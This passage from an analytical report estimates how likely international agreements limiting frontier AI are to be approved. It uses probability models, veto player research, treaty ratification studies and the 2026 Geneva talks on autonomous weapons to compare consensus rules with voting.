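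The mistake arises because p^n falls so steeply. A few refusals are enough to defeat an agreement, so more agreements succeed when refusals cluster in conditions where the agreement would fail anyway than when they are spread evenly over every attempt. Averaging had the opposite effect with the doubtful Senate. When actors differ from each other, averaging hides the one least likely to approve, but when their chances of approving rise and fall together, it makes failure look more likely than it is.

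Early approvals are also more informative when the decisions share a cause. If the first three of the 20 actors agree, the chance that the climate is good rises from 50% to 88%, and the chance that the other 17 all agree is 0.63. If the decisions were independent at 0.74, three approvals would raise the chance of success only from 0.002 to 0.006. If the first actor refuses, the climate is 25 times more likely to be bad than good, so it would probably be better to wait than to ask that actor again at once.

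The climate has to stay favourable until everyone has decided. If elections halfway through reset it, so that the last ten actors face a new even chance of a good or bad climate, the chance that all 20 agree falls from 0.33 to 0.17.

The same actor's decisions are usually linked too. The training cap's 22 clearances come from nine actors, who would seldom approve the treaty at one step and reject it at the next without a reason. If each clearance has a 0.95 chance and all 22 are independent, the chance that all are given is 0.32. If each actor decides once and sticks to that decision, the chance is 0.95^9, or 0.63. It rises to 0.70 if the three Chinese bodies in effect make a single decision. If 0.95 is roughly right, the true chance is probably between 0.32 and 0.70, because actors sometimes change their minds when elections or new demands come between two steps.

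Limits on the chance that everyone agrees can be calculated without knowing how the decisions are linked. The chance is at most that of the least willing actor agreeing, and at least 1 minus the sum of the separate chances of refusal, or zero if that sum exceeds 1. For 22 approvals, each with a 0.99 chance of being given, the limits are 0.78 and 0.99, which may be precise enough to act on. If each chance is 0.95, the limits are 0 and 0.95, so any useful estimate must include a judgement about what the actors have in common.

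### Agreements that need only some of the approvals

Most treaties can begin without every state that negotiated them. Suppose ten states negotiate a treaty, and each ratifies independently with probability 0.8. All ten ratify with probability 0.107. If the treaty needs any seven of them, the calculation must also include the cases in which exactly seven, eight or nine ratify. The chance of exactly k ratifications is:

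C(10, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k states from ten. C(10, 7) is 120, which gives a probability of 0.201 that exactly seven states approve. The probabilities for eight, nine and ten are 0.302, 0.268 and 0.107, so the probability that at least seven approve is 0.879. Requiring seven approvals instead of all ten makes the treaty about eight times as likely to enter into force.

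Some thresholds name particular states. If two named states must ratify, together with any five of the other eight, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.944 = 0.604. The previous rule also requires seven ratifications, so the whole difference comes from naming two of the states. Requiring only three of the other eight would raise the chance only to 0.639, because it can never exceed the 0.64 chance that both named states ratify. Persuading the named states would help more, since raising their chances from 0.8 to 0.9 each would bring the overall chance to 0.76.

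If a treaty is useful only when a particular state joins, the chance of a useful treaty can't exceed the chance that this state ratifies, just as a state named in the entry-into-force rule limits the chance of entry into force. If the two states in the example were the United States and China, a frontier AI treaty that needed any seven ratifications would enter into force with probability 0.879, but the probability that it would do so with both countries having ratified would be at most 0.64.

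A threshold offers less advantage when the same causes affect many states' decisions. Suppose each state's chance of ratifying still averages 0.8, but is 0.98 in a good climate and 0.62 in a bad one, and the two climates are equally likely. The probability that all ten states ratify rises from 0.107 to 0.41, while the probability that at least seven do falls from 0.879 to 0.72. A threshold protects a treaty against a few isolated refusals, but helps much less when many states refuse at the same time.

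### How long the approvals take

Even if everyone eventually agrees, the agreement may come too late. Suppose ten approvals take six months each on average, and the waiting times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an actor who has not yet decided is equally likely to decide in the next month, however long the request has been pending. That is a simplification, since many legislatures have fixed calendars, but it allows for the few approvals that take far longer than the rest.

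If each actor waits for the one before, the average times add up to 60 months. If all ten start together, the total time is that of the slowest. With ten actors at work, the first approval arrives after an average of 6/10 of a month. Nine are then left, so the next takes another 6/9 of a month, and so on until the last actor, who takes a further six months on average:

6 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 17.6 months

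Seeking the ten approvals in parallel therefore takes about 18 months instead of 60. The timing is also more reliable, with a 98% chance of having all ten within three years, compared with 8% when they are sought in sequence.

Some steps in approving a treaty must happen in sequence. In the EU, the Commission, Parliament and the Council have to act in turn. But the EU, the US Senate and China's Standing Committee do not have to wait for each other. Governments sometimes choose to act in sequence anyway, because none of them wants to accept limits before its rivals do.

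Persistence also takes time. With up to three tries at a 0.8 chance of approval, each actor averages 1.24 tries. If every try takes six months, ten approvals in sequence take about 74 months on average instead of 60. A bandwagon takes time too, because later actors wait to see what the earlier ones decide. Negotiators may have to choose between asking everyone at once, which is faster, and asking the most influential actors first, which may win more approvals.

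Delay also gives political support more time to collapse. If there is a 20% chance each year that a change of government or a crisis ends an agreement's prospects, the agreement has a 72% chance of surviving an 18-month process and a 33% chance of surviving a five-year one. The slower agreement would fail about two times in three even if nobody refused to approve it.

A threshold can shorten the wait considerably. If ten states begin ratification together and all eventually ratify, the seventh ratification arrives after an average of 6.6 months. The last three take another 11 months on average, which is most of the wait for a treaty that needs all ten.

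## Checking the estimate against the record of vetoes and ratification

Multiplying probabilities treats every approval as a separate risk, regardless of who gives it. Political scientists usually start from what each actor wants, and several have tested whether countries where more actors hold a veto join fewer treaties or take longer to ratify them. Their work suggests that some approvals add almost no risk of refusal, while others, such as a two-thirds vote, add a lot.

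### Positions on a line

In veto player theory, an actor accepts any change that brings policy closer to the position it most prefers. Suppose AI training policies range from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban), and the existing policy is at 2. Government A most prefers 5, so it accepts anything between 2 and 8. Government B most prefers 8, so it accepts anything above 2. The win-set, the range of policies both governments accept, therefore runs from 2 to 8.

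The table shows what happens if a third government also gets a veto.

| Third government's position | Changes it would accept | New win-set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Between 2 and 10 | Between 2 and 8, as before |
| 9 | Anything above 2 | Between 2 and 8, as before |
| 3 | Between 2 and 4 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 1 | Between 0 and 2 | Empty |

The government at 6 changes nothing because it lies between A and B. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls this absorption. If A and B both prefer a proposal to the existing policy, they are both on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the proposal and that policy. Any government between them is on that side too, so it also prefers the proposal. This holds wherever the existing policy lies, and would still hold if 20 more governments joined between A and B.

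The government at 9 is harmless only because of where the existing policy is. If that policy were at 8.5, A and B would both want to lower it, and the government at 9 would refuse.

The distance between actors can therefore matter more than their number. Two governments at 1 and 9 can block any change to a policy between them, which is 80% of the line. Ten governments spread between 5 and 6 can do this on only 10% of the line. In the formula that multiplies conditional probabilities, an absorbed actor's chance of agreeing is 1 once the actors on either side have agreed.

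To count veto players, Tsebelis lists the institutions whose consent the constitution requires, replaces a chamber with its governing parties if a stable coalition controls it, and finally removes any player who is absorbed. A French president who belongs to the parliamentary majority drops out of the count, but one from the other side stays in. In the 1980s, President Mitterrand refused to sign a right-wing majority's ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In the United States, Tsebelis counts the House, the Senate and the president separately even when one party controls all three, because members of Congress do not reliably vote with their party.

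Only three or four of the nine actors in the training-cap example may therefore matter. But a treaty covers more than one issue, and an actor is absorbed only if its position on all of them lies within the area enclosed by the others' positions. A defence ministry with a moderate view on the size of the cap but an extreme one on foreign inspectors would still have an effective veto. Even actors that are absorbed can cause delay.

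### Negotiating abroad and at home

A government negotiating a treaty has to find terms that foreign governments will accept and that will pass at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. He quotes Robert Strauss, the chief US negotiator in the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s, as saying that he spent as much time bargaining with Congress, industry and labour as with other countries.

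International and domestic negotiations can help each other. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1% of its national income, Japan promised to aim for 7% growth, and the United States promised to end price controls on domestic oil. Each promise faced strong opposition at home, and Congress had blocked oil price decontrol under two earlier presidents. Yet the governments carried out almost all of the package. Putnam found that in each country a faction in the government already wanted the policy but was too weak to get it adopted. Foreign pressure gave that faction an argument. American officials invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports, and Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended to be reluctant about a stimulus he privately favoured.

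Bonn is a problem for any estimate that fixes each actor's chance of agreeing in advance, because the negotiation changed those chances. Putnam chose the case because it succeeded. He thought foreign pressure would have failed without allies inside each government, so it is worth finding out whether a proposed AI treaty has such allies before assuming diplomacy will create them.

Domestic vetoes can also weaken an agreement without stopping it. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) shows this with a model in which two leaders negotiate a trade policy and a legislature can only accept or reject the result. Suppose the foreign leader wants a tariff of 2%, the president wants 4% and the legislature wants 7%. If the existing tariff is 8%, the leaders would settle on 4% without the legislature. But the legislature will accept nothing below 6%, because 6% is as far from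 its preferred 7% as the existing tariff is, so the leaders agree on 6%. If the existing tariff is already 6%, the legislature rejects every cut and there is no deal, although both leaders want one. A legislature that wanted lower tariffs than the president would have no effect.

All this depends on knowing what the actors want. The political scientist Steffen Ganghof has criticised veto player research because scholars often infer preferences after the fact. If a treaty fails, they can easily conclude that a veto player opposed it, and if it passes, that the doubtful ones were absorbed. Such explanations can fit any outcome, so they can't be used to predict one. Anyone who places governments and legislatures on a line for an AI treaty should write down the positions before the vote, using evidence such as votes on related bills, and test how the result changes if one important position is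 wrong.

### Trade and investment agreements

Mansfield and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming only that some veto players favour freer trade and others oppose it, without specifying which. On that assumption, a country with more veto players is more likely to have one that will reject a trade agreement.

They checked this reasoning with a simulation of 500 imaginary countries, each with between one and six veto players at random positions. They paired the countries, placed the existing policy at random, and counted a deal as possible if that policy lay outside the whole range of the pair's positions. Pairs with more veto players reached fewer deals. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If a pair has n veto players in total, there are n + 1 random points including the existing policy, and each is equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. Therefore:

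chance that a deal is possible = 2/(n + 1)

With two players this is 67%, with 12 it is 15%, and with 30 it is 6%. Multiplying independent probabilities that also give 67% for two players would give 9% for 12 and 0.2% for 30. Multiplication is too pessimistic here because each new player is increasingly likely to land between existing players.

Mansfield and colleagues studied real countries' preferential trade agreements, in which members lower trade barriers for each other. Their data cover 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, with about 340,000 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year. They measured veto players with political scientist Witold Henisz's index, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a country has more independent branches of government and when different parties control them. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no outcome,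 and adjusted for wealth, distance, alliances, level of democracy and other factors.

Raising one country's index from the average, about 0.18, to the highest level in the data, about 0.7, cut the estimated chance of an agreement by more than 50%. Raising both countries' indexes cut it by more than 75%. These reductions are large, but the chance was already small, since a pair of countries formed an agreement in only about 0.7% of the years observed. The estimates show how much less often heavily constrained governments make trade agreements, not the chance that a particular legislature will approve a particular treaty.

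*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) examines a later stage, the wait between signing and entry into force. It uses 2,595 bilateral investment treaties, which protect companies from one country that invest in the other. Because the treaties' terms are much alike, differences in timing are more likely to come from the countries than from the text. By 2007, almost 80% were in force, and more than 90% of those had entered into force within five years of signing. Some countries ratified far fewer. Brazil had ratified none of the 14 it signed in the 1990s, while all 15 of Japan's were in force.

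Each treaty received a score from 0 to 3 for the harder of the two countries' ratification procedures:

- 0 if no legislative approval was necessary;
- 1 for a simple majority in one chamber;
- 2 for simple majorities in two chambers;
- 3 for a supermajority, such as two-thirds, in at least one chamber.

Haftel and Thompson estimated that raising this score to one standard deviation above the average lowered the rate at which waiting treaties entered into force by more than 25%. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait becomes at least a third longer, so an average wait of six months would grow to at least eight. In their model, almost every treaty that needed no legislative vote was in force within five years, compared with about half of those that needed majorities in two chambers.

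Wider political constraints, measured with another version of Henisz's index, mattered less. A rise of one standard deviation lowered the rate by about 8%. Treaties also took effect sooner when both countries had a good record of ratifying earlier ones. These results are a reason, when listing clearances, to pay close attention to the formal voting rule and to look up how long each country's recent treaties have taken. They are weaker evidence about refusal, because the model treats a treaty that will never be ratified the same as one still waiting.

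### Environmental treaties

An investment treaty needs only two countries, so each government knows that refusing would end it. A treaty on frontier AI would be more like an environmental treaty, where many governments share the benefits and each is tempted to leave the burdens to others.

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, tracked year by year whether about 160 countries ratified each of 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Requiring legislative approval had no significant effect on ratification overall. Countries that needed only a simple majority were no slower to ratify than countries that needed no vote, but a supermajority requirement lowered the odds of ratifying in a given year by about a third. The United States alone did not account for this result.

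Absorption is a likely explanation. In most parliamentary systems the government already controls a majority, so a simple majority vote adds a step without adding anyone who disagrees. A two-thirds vote usually needs support from the opposition, whose position may be far from the government's. Haftel and Thompson's finding is compatible with this, because even a supportive legislature has a crowded calendar and can delay a treaty.

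Countries were also less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, which Spilker and Koubi defined as having at least two of three features: numerical targets or similarly specific obligations, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. Hard treaties had about 24% lower odds of ratification. The Kyoto Protocol counts as hard, and the 1992 UN climate convention as soft. A country was more than twice as likely to ratify a soft treaty that needed a simple majority as a hard one that needed a supermajority. The training cap would be a hard treaty, and it would need a supermajority in the US Senate if it took the treaty route.

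These estimates are somewhat uncertain. Spilker and Koubi applied voting rules from constitutions as they stood in 2007 to earlier decades, although removing countries that had recently changed their political systems did not alter the main results. They also measured how specific a treaty's duties were, not how much they would cost, so a treaty with precise targets counts as hard even if complying costs little.

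Other countries' decisions had the largest effect. With every other variable at its average, a country's chance of ratifying in a given year was about ten percentage points higher for the treaty with the most ratifications than for one with an average number, in data where that chance was usually below 1%. Early ratifications may persuade later governments, as in Bowen's bandwagon, but the data do not distinguish this from a treaty being popular among governments that decide independently.

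Signatures may also influence the legislatures that vote later. Legislators often know less than the government about a technical problem and may suspect it of exaggerating the danger. Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2016) argue that when several well-informed countries sign publicly, legislators elsewhere can infer that the problem is important. In data on 126 environmental agreements, treaties were more likely to be ratified if the signatories included countries with a lot of general knowledge or expertise on the issue. For AI, this would be a reason to seek early signatures from countries with strong technical institutes, even small countries that train no frontier models.

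A country's own signature also predicts ratification. *Signing as Signalling in International Environmental Agreements* (Nazarova, Di Maria and Lazarova, 2024) found that signing significantly raised the probability of ratifying, using data on 52 agreements and 203 countries from 1975 to 2017. This is consistent with signing acting as a signal, but governments also tend to sign what they already expect to ratify. A signature is therefore a good reason to raise the estimate for that country, but a weaker reason to think that pressing a reluctant government to sign will persuade its legislature to ratify.

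### The study of 99 democracies

Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann (2017) offer the most direct challenge to the idea that vetoes reduce agreement. Their paper, *Domestic institutions and the ratification of international agreements*, counts the new treaties that 99 democracies joined each year between 1975 and 2010, about six per country on average, and tests four measures of veto players. Three had no significant association with the number of treaties, and the fourth had a weak negative association that they did not find convincing. The number of actors who had to approve a treaty under the constitution also made no clear difference.

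The fourth measure is the same version of Henisz's index that Mansfield and colleagues used, so the choice of index cannot explain the disagreement. Its estimated effect was also much smaller in the study of democracies, where a rise of one standard deviation went with only about 3% fewer new treaties.

The two studies covered different kinds of agreements. Trade agreements create losers, such as farmers and manufacturers who face new competition, and these groups have reason to find a veto player who will defend them. Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann counted all kinds of treaties together, including many that few people at home would oppose. If veto players object only to costly treaties, their effect could be hidden in a count made up mostly of routine ones.

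The samples also differ because Mansfield and colleagues included dictatorships, many of which score zero on the index, while Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann left them out. Excluding dictatorships made the countries more comparable but removed many of the governments with the fewest constraints. A count of treaties also cannot show whether veto players weakened them, as the legislature did in the tariff example.

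Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann suggest another explanation, that two real effects cancel out. A government with few constraints may join treaties because nobody trusts its promises otherwise, while one with many may join to get around opponents at home, as some governments are thought to do when they accept International Monetary Fund loan conditions. Kiesow Cortez and Gutmann also point out that an earlier study by Tom Ginsburg found more treaty-making in federal states and in countries with two legislative chambers, the opposite of what a count of vetoes would predict.

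A limit on frontier AI resembles the trade and environmental agreements more than the average treaty in the UN's collection, because it would impose losses on a few rich companies and probably on armed forces, both of which have access to veto players. The trade and environmental results are therefore the better guide, and the null result is mainly a reason not to lower an estimate just because a constitution names many institutions. It matters more whether any of those institutions represents those who would lose, and whether the voting rule lets a minority block approval.

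### The US Senate's record

The Senate has rarely voted down a treaty. Since 1789 it has approved more than 1,500 and rejected only about 20, an approval rate of roughly 99% among treaties put to a vote. But several of the defeats were important, and in some of them most senators voted in favour but fell short of the required two-thirds. The Treaty of Versailles, which would have taken the United States into the League of Nations, failed its final vote in 1920 by 49 to 35. A UN convention on the rights of disabled people failed in 2012 by 61 to 38. The nuclear test ban treaty failed to win even a simple majority in 1999, losing by 48 to 51.

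Dozens of other treaties have stalled without a vote, which doesn't count as a rejection. President Carter sent the Senate a UN convention on discrimination against women in 1980, and President Clinton sent it the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1994, but the full Senate has never voted on either. Carter also asked the Senate to stop considering SALT II, an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

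Some treaties never reach the Senate. In 1997, senators voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never submitted it to the Senate.

This is a selection effect. Governments seldom submit treaties they expect to be rejected, so most treaties that come to a vote have good prospects. Suppose a president could negotiate 100 treaties, of which 60 have a 0.95 chance of Senate approval and 40 have a 0.2 chance. If the president submits only the first 60, the Senate will approve about 57, a rate of 95%. If the president submitted all 100, the Senate would approve about 65.

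Governments begin filtering out treaties that might fail ratification before negotiators meet. US officials told Haftel and Thompson that they open talks on investment treaties only when they think success is very likely, and that they hesitate to start with countries that may not ratify. In the tariff model, leaders who know exactly what the legislature will accept never lose a ratification vote, however much the legislature limits what they can sign. A legislature may therefore have rejected no treaties either because it approves nearly everything or because governments avoid signing treaties it would reject.

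When governments misjudge a legislature, the reason may have little to do with the treaty. Russia's parliament never ratified the investment treaty that Russia and the United States signed in 1992, and one American official complained that the parliament's concerns were impossible to anticipate. In 2010, according to Haftel and Thompson, Senate Republicans held up New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, as part of a broad political strategy and not because of its effect on national security. The Senate eventually approved it 71 to 26.

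For the training cap, 99% would be a reasonable starting point only after a president had counted the votes and decided to submit the treaty. Even then, the cap's cost to powerful companies would be a reason to lower the estimate. Before negotiations begin, the estimate has to multiply the chance that a president will ever submit such a treaty by the chance that the Senate will then approve it. If these are 0.3 and 0.9, the treaty has a 0.27 chance of being approved. Most of the Senate's influence is then on the first number, because fear of losing the vote is one of the main reasons a president would not submit the treaty.

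## Choosing how states adopt the text: consensus or a vote

Under a consensus rule, any state in the negotiations can block the text, so every state has influence over it. The Senate has similar influence over treaties, because a president who expects to lose the Senate vote may never sign. Consensus is slightly looser than unanimity, since a state with doubts can stay silent instead of voting yes.

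The main alternative to consensus is a vote. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a treaty's text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A state that loses the vote cannot stop the others from adopting the text, but it can still avoid being bound by refusing to ratify the treaty.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

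In November 2026, governments met in Geneva for the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework convention with five protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. For more than ten years, they had discussed autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets without human intervention. At the conference, they had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

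Most of them wanted to. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced during the week that *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its members. Treaty conferences usually require a two-thirds majority, which would be 86 states, so a mandate to negotiate would probably have passed under that rule.

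Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, made the starting proposal. It gave negotiators 15 days in each of the next two years to complete a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had wanted 25 days and a draft by the end of 2027.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules and argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia had not stated its position publicly but had resisted a binding agreement before. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate an instrument and leave its legal status open.

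The consensus rule required all 128 parties to accept even the agenda, so Russia was able to block it as soon as the conference opened. It did so in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that diplomats had expected this because Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union speak.

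The fullest account of the week's drafting, which the table follows, is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold criticizes the consensus process and works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. But some of the wording he reports also appears in a draft that Reuters saw on the Friday, quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

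| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
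| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The majority conceded most of these changes to get Russia and the United States to agree. At 2:00 the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3:30, and the conference ended shortly after 4:00.

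Delegates also heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. This is Putnam's two-level game, in which a negotiator gains leverage by pointing to limits set at home. The other delegations could not easily check whether the limit was real, and by then they could only give way or leave without an agreement.

A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The CCW's members must then agree by consensus on its legal status, so Russia and the United States can each refuse again.

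### Was the result worth having?

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the outcome. Its press release, reprinted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), called the mandate "a significant step forward". The Swiss also argued that the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate mandate for a treaty. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained that the military powers had put up many obstacles, but said that a protocol was still possible and the mandate was short. Other negotiators told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

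The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, called the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years. Løvold concluded that Russia and the United States had got what they wanted.

That applies more to the legal status than to the timetable, since the United States asked for five years and got two. The final text is closest to what Britain, France and Germany proposed.

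The Swiss case is also stronger if we compare the new mandate with the experts' previous one, from 2023, instead of with Schialer's proposal. The 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature, while the new one is to draft the instrument itself. That is progress, but it took three years, and nobody has yet accepted a limit on a weapon.

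### How a consensus rule weakens a text

At the Geneva conference, the most likely outcome was a weak agreement rather than none, because whenever a state objected, the others could change the wording until it stopped objecting. Multiplying probabilities would have given a poor forecast because that method treats the text as fixed. If each of 128 states independently has a 0.99 chance of accepting a fixed text, the chance that nobody objects is 0.28.

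Suppose nine states are negotiating where to set AI policy on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban), and the existing policy is at 2. Two of them most prefer 3, so they accept nothing above 4. The other seven most prefer 5 or more, and would all accept 7. Under a consensus rule, the text can't go beyond 4. Under a two-thirds rule, a text at 7 passes by seven votes to two.

If the two reluctant states preferred the existing policy, no change could pass by consensus. Something like this has happened at the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body that has had a mandate to negotiate a treaty on fissile material since 1995. Its members need consensus even on their programme of work. In 2009 they agreed on one for the first time in over a decade, but Pakistan then blocked the steps needed to carry it out. Pakistan feared that a ban on new production would preserve India's larger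 stocks, and wanted the treaty to cover existing material too. Several nuclear powers rejected that, so no weaker text could satisfy everyone.

Weakening a text may also fail to win over the state that asked for the changes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no system of inspections, and in 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol to add one. By spring 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise of about 200 pages. It limited visits to laboratories and protected commercial secrets, partly at US request. In July the United States rejected it anyway, saying that it would not catch cheats but would put companies' secrets and biodefence work at risk. The other governments had made the inspections less intrusive to satisfy the United States, and this made it easier for the United States to argue that they would not catch cheats.

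The other states could have tried to finish the protocol without the United States, but did not. At a review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The parties did not set up another group to work on verification until 2022. An AI treaty with inspections would face the same objection, because inspectors would need to see training code and data that companies and armed forces want to keep secret.

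### Leaving the consensus forum

Supporters of a stronger treaty can move to a forum where no single state can block them. In May 1996, the CCW's members agreed by consensus to tighten their rules on landmines but not to ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. The rules at the final negotiations in Oslo allowed states to adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when it could not get enough support. The remaining states adopted the ban without a vote, and 122 states signed it in December.

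The treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, has a similar history. States in the CCW failed to agree on a strong negotiating mandate in 2006, so Norway began separate talks in February 2007. By May 2008, 107 states had adopted a ban in Dublin. The United States was absent, but its allies obtained a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons. Moving the talks out of the CCW therefore reduced American influence on the text but did not remove it.

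A consensus rule also protects states that want a stronger text, provided they are willing to accept having no new agreement. In 2011, the United States and other large producers tried to get a weaker cluster munitions protocol through the CCW. About 50 states refused it because they thought it would make weapons they had already banned look legitimate. Those states could fall back on their own treaty. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons had no such treaty in 2026, and Brazil's ambassador told the meeting that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", The Straits Times reported.

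States adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires governments to assess the risks before exporting conventional weapons, by a vote after two attempts at consensus failed. The United States had agreed to negotiations only if they ran by consensus. The first conference failed in July 2012, after the United States and others asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, only Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text. Its supporters took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

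| Treaty | Time from launch to adopted text | Major powers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | 11 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 15 months | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | More than six years | Russia and India; the United States signed but never ratified |

China abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted for it, after years of consensus talks had produced a text it could support, but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

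For many years, the landmine ban influenced even countries that had not joined it, and most countries stopped exporting mines whether or not they were members. But the treaty eventually lost members because Russia stayed outside it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all left, and Al-Monitor (2026) attributes their withdrawals to Russian threats. Members of an AI treaty might leave for the same reason if a rival outside it kept building more capable systems.

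Campaigners have long wanted to take autonomous weapons out of the CCW as well. The CCW's previous review conference also ended without a conclusive agreement (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). Amnesty International UK compared that failure with the conditions that led to the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Fortune (2021) reported hopes that the failure would push the talks into a forum where a few states could not block them, but five years later the main talks were still in the CCW.

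The supporters had votes elsewhere, since 163 countries backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. A more likely reason than a lack of votes is that a ban would achieve less without the countries that develop the most advanced systems. The landmine treaty had an immediate effect even without the largest powers, because many of the states that joined it had stocks of their own to destroy.

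### When to choose a vote

Voting usually produces a text sooner, and consensus gives powerful states a reason to keep negotiating. The better choice depends on how much the agreement would lose if the outvoted states stayed out. In the example with nine states, consensus moves policy by at most two points, from 2 to 4, and a vote moves it by five, from 2 to 7. If a treaty's benefit is the change in policy multiplied by the share of AI development it covers, and the two outvoted states refuse to join, voting is better only if those states account for less than 60% of that development. If they account for 80%, the treaty adopted by vote would achieve half as much as the one adopted by consensus.

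The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Outsiders may follow some of the rules anyway, as they did with landmine exports, or members may refuse to comply while their rivals are free to ignore the treaty. But for a limit on frontier AI, outvoting the United States or China would probably lose more than it gained, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

Adoption is more likely if a majority can outvote states with little frontier AI. If 100 states negotiate, and each independently has a 0.99 chance of accepting a fixed text, the chance that nobody objects is 0.37. If only the United States, China and the European Union can block the text, the chance that none of them objects is 0.97. Negotiators could therefore require a two-thirds majority that includes those three. For the three-party training cap, a consensus rule doesn't make adoption less likely, because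 all three parties are indispensable.

Some international organisations already give their members unequal votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough note, describes Intelsat, set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under its early rules, important decisions needed the US votes plus 12.5% of the total, so the United States had to win over some European members. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the United States could get without European support. Weighted votes make it easier to attract powerful states, but weaker states often resent them. Security organisations more often require unanimity, so large military powers may expect a full veto over an AI treaty.

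Negotiators can also combine the two rules by seeking consensus until a fixed date and then voting. The states that drafted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea worked by consensus for most of nine years, then adopted it in 1982 by 130 votes to 4. The United States voted against it and has never joined. A final vote cannot make an indispensable state ratify, but it prevents a minor state from delaying the text.

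Adopting a text by vote can also move the problem to a later stage. In 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, where it passed by 158 votes to 3. India has still not signed, and the treaty cannot enter into force without it.

Negotiators should settle the voting rule before the talks begin, because once a forum works by consensus, any state that benefits from the rule can block a change to it. Chairs sometimes declare consensus over an objection, as Mexico's foreign minister did at the 2010 climate talks in Cancún when only Bolivia was still opposed. A chair would be very unlikely to overrule the United States or China in this way.

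### Signs that a text is being emptied

A single concession can look minor at three in the morning, so negotiators need to track the changes from the first draft to the latest. The Geneva drafts suggest several things to look for:

- The verb commits states to less. "Negotiate" became "elaborate", which lets experts draft a text without their governments promising to conclude a treaty.
- The product loses its legal form. A "protocol" would have been binding, but an "instrument" need not be.
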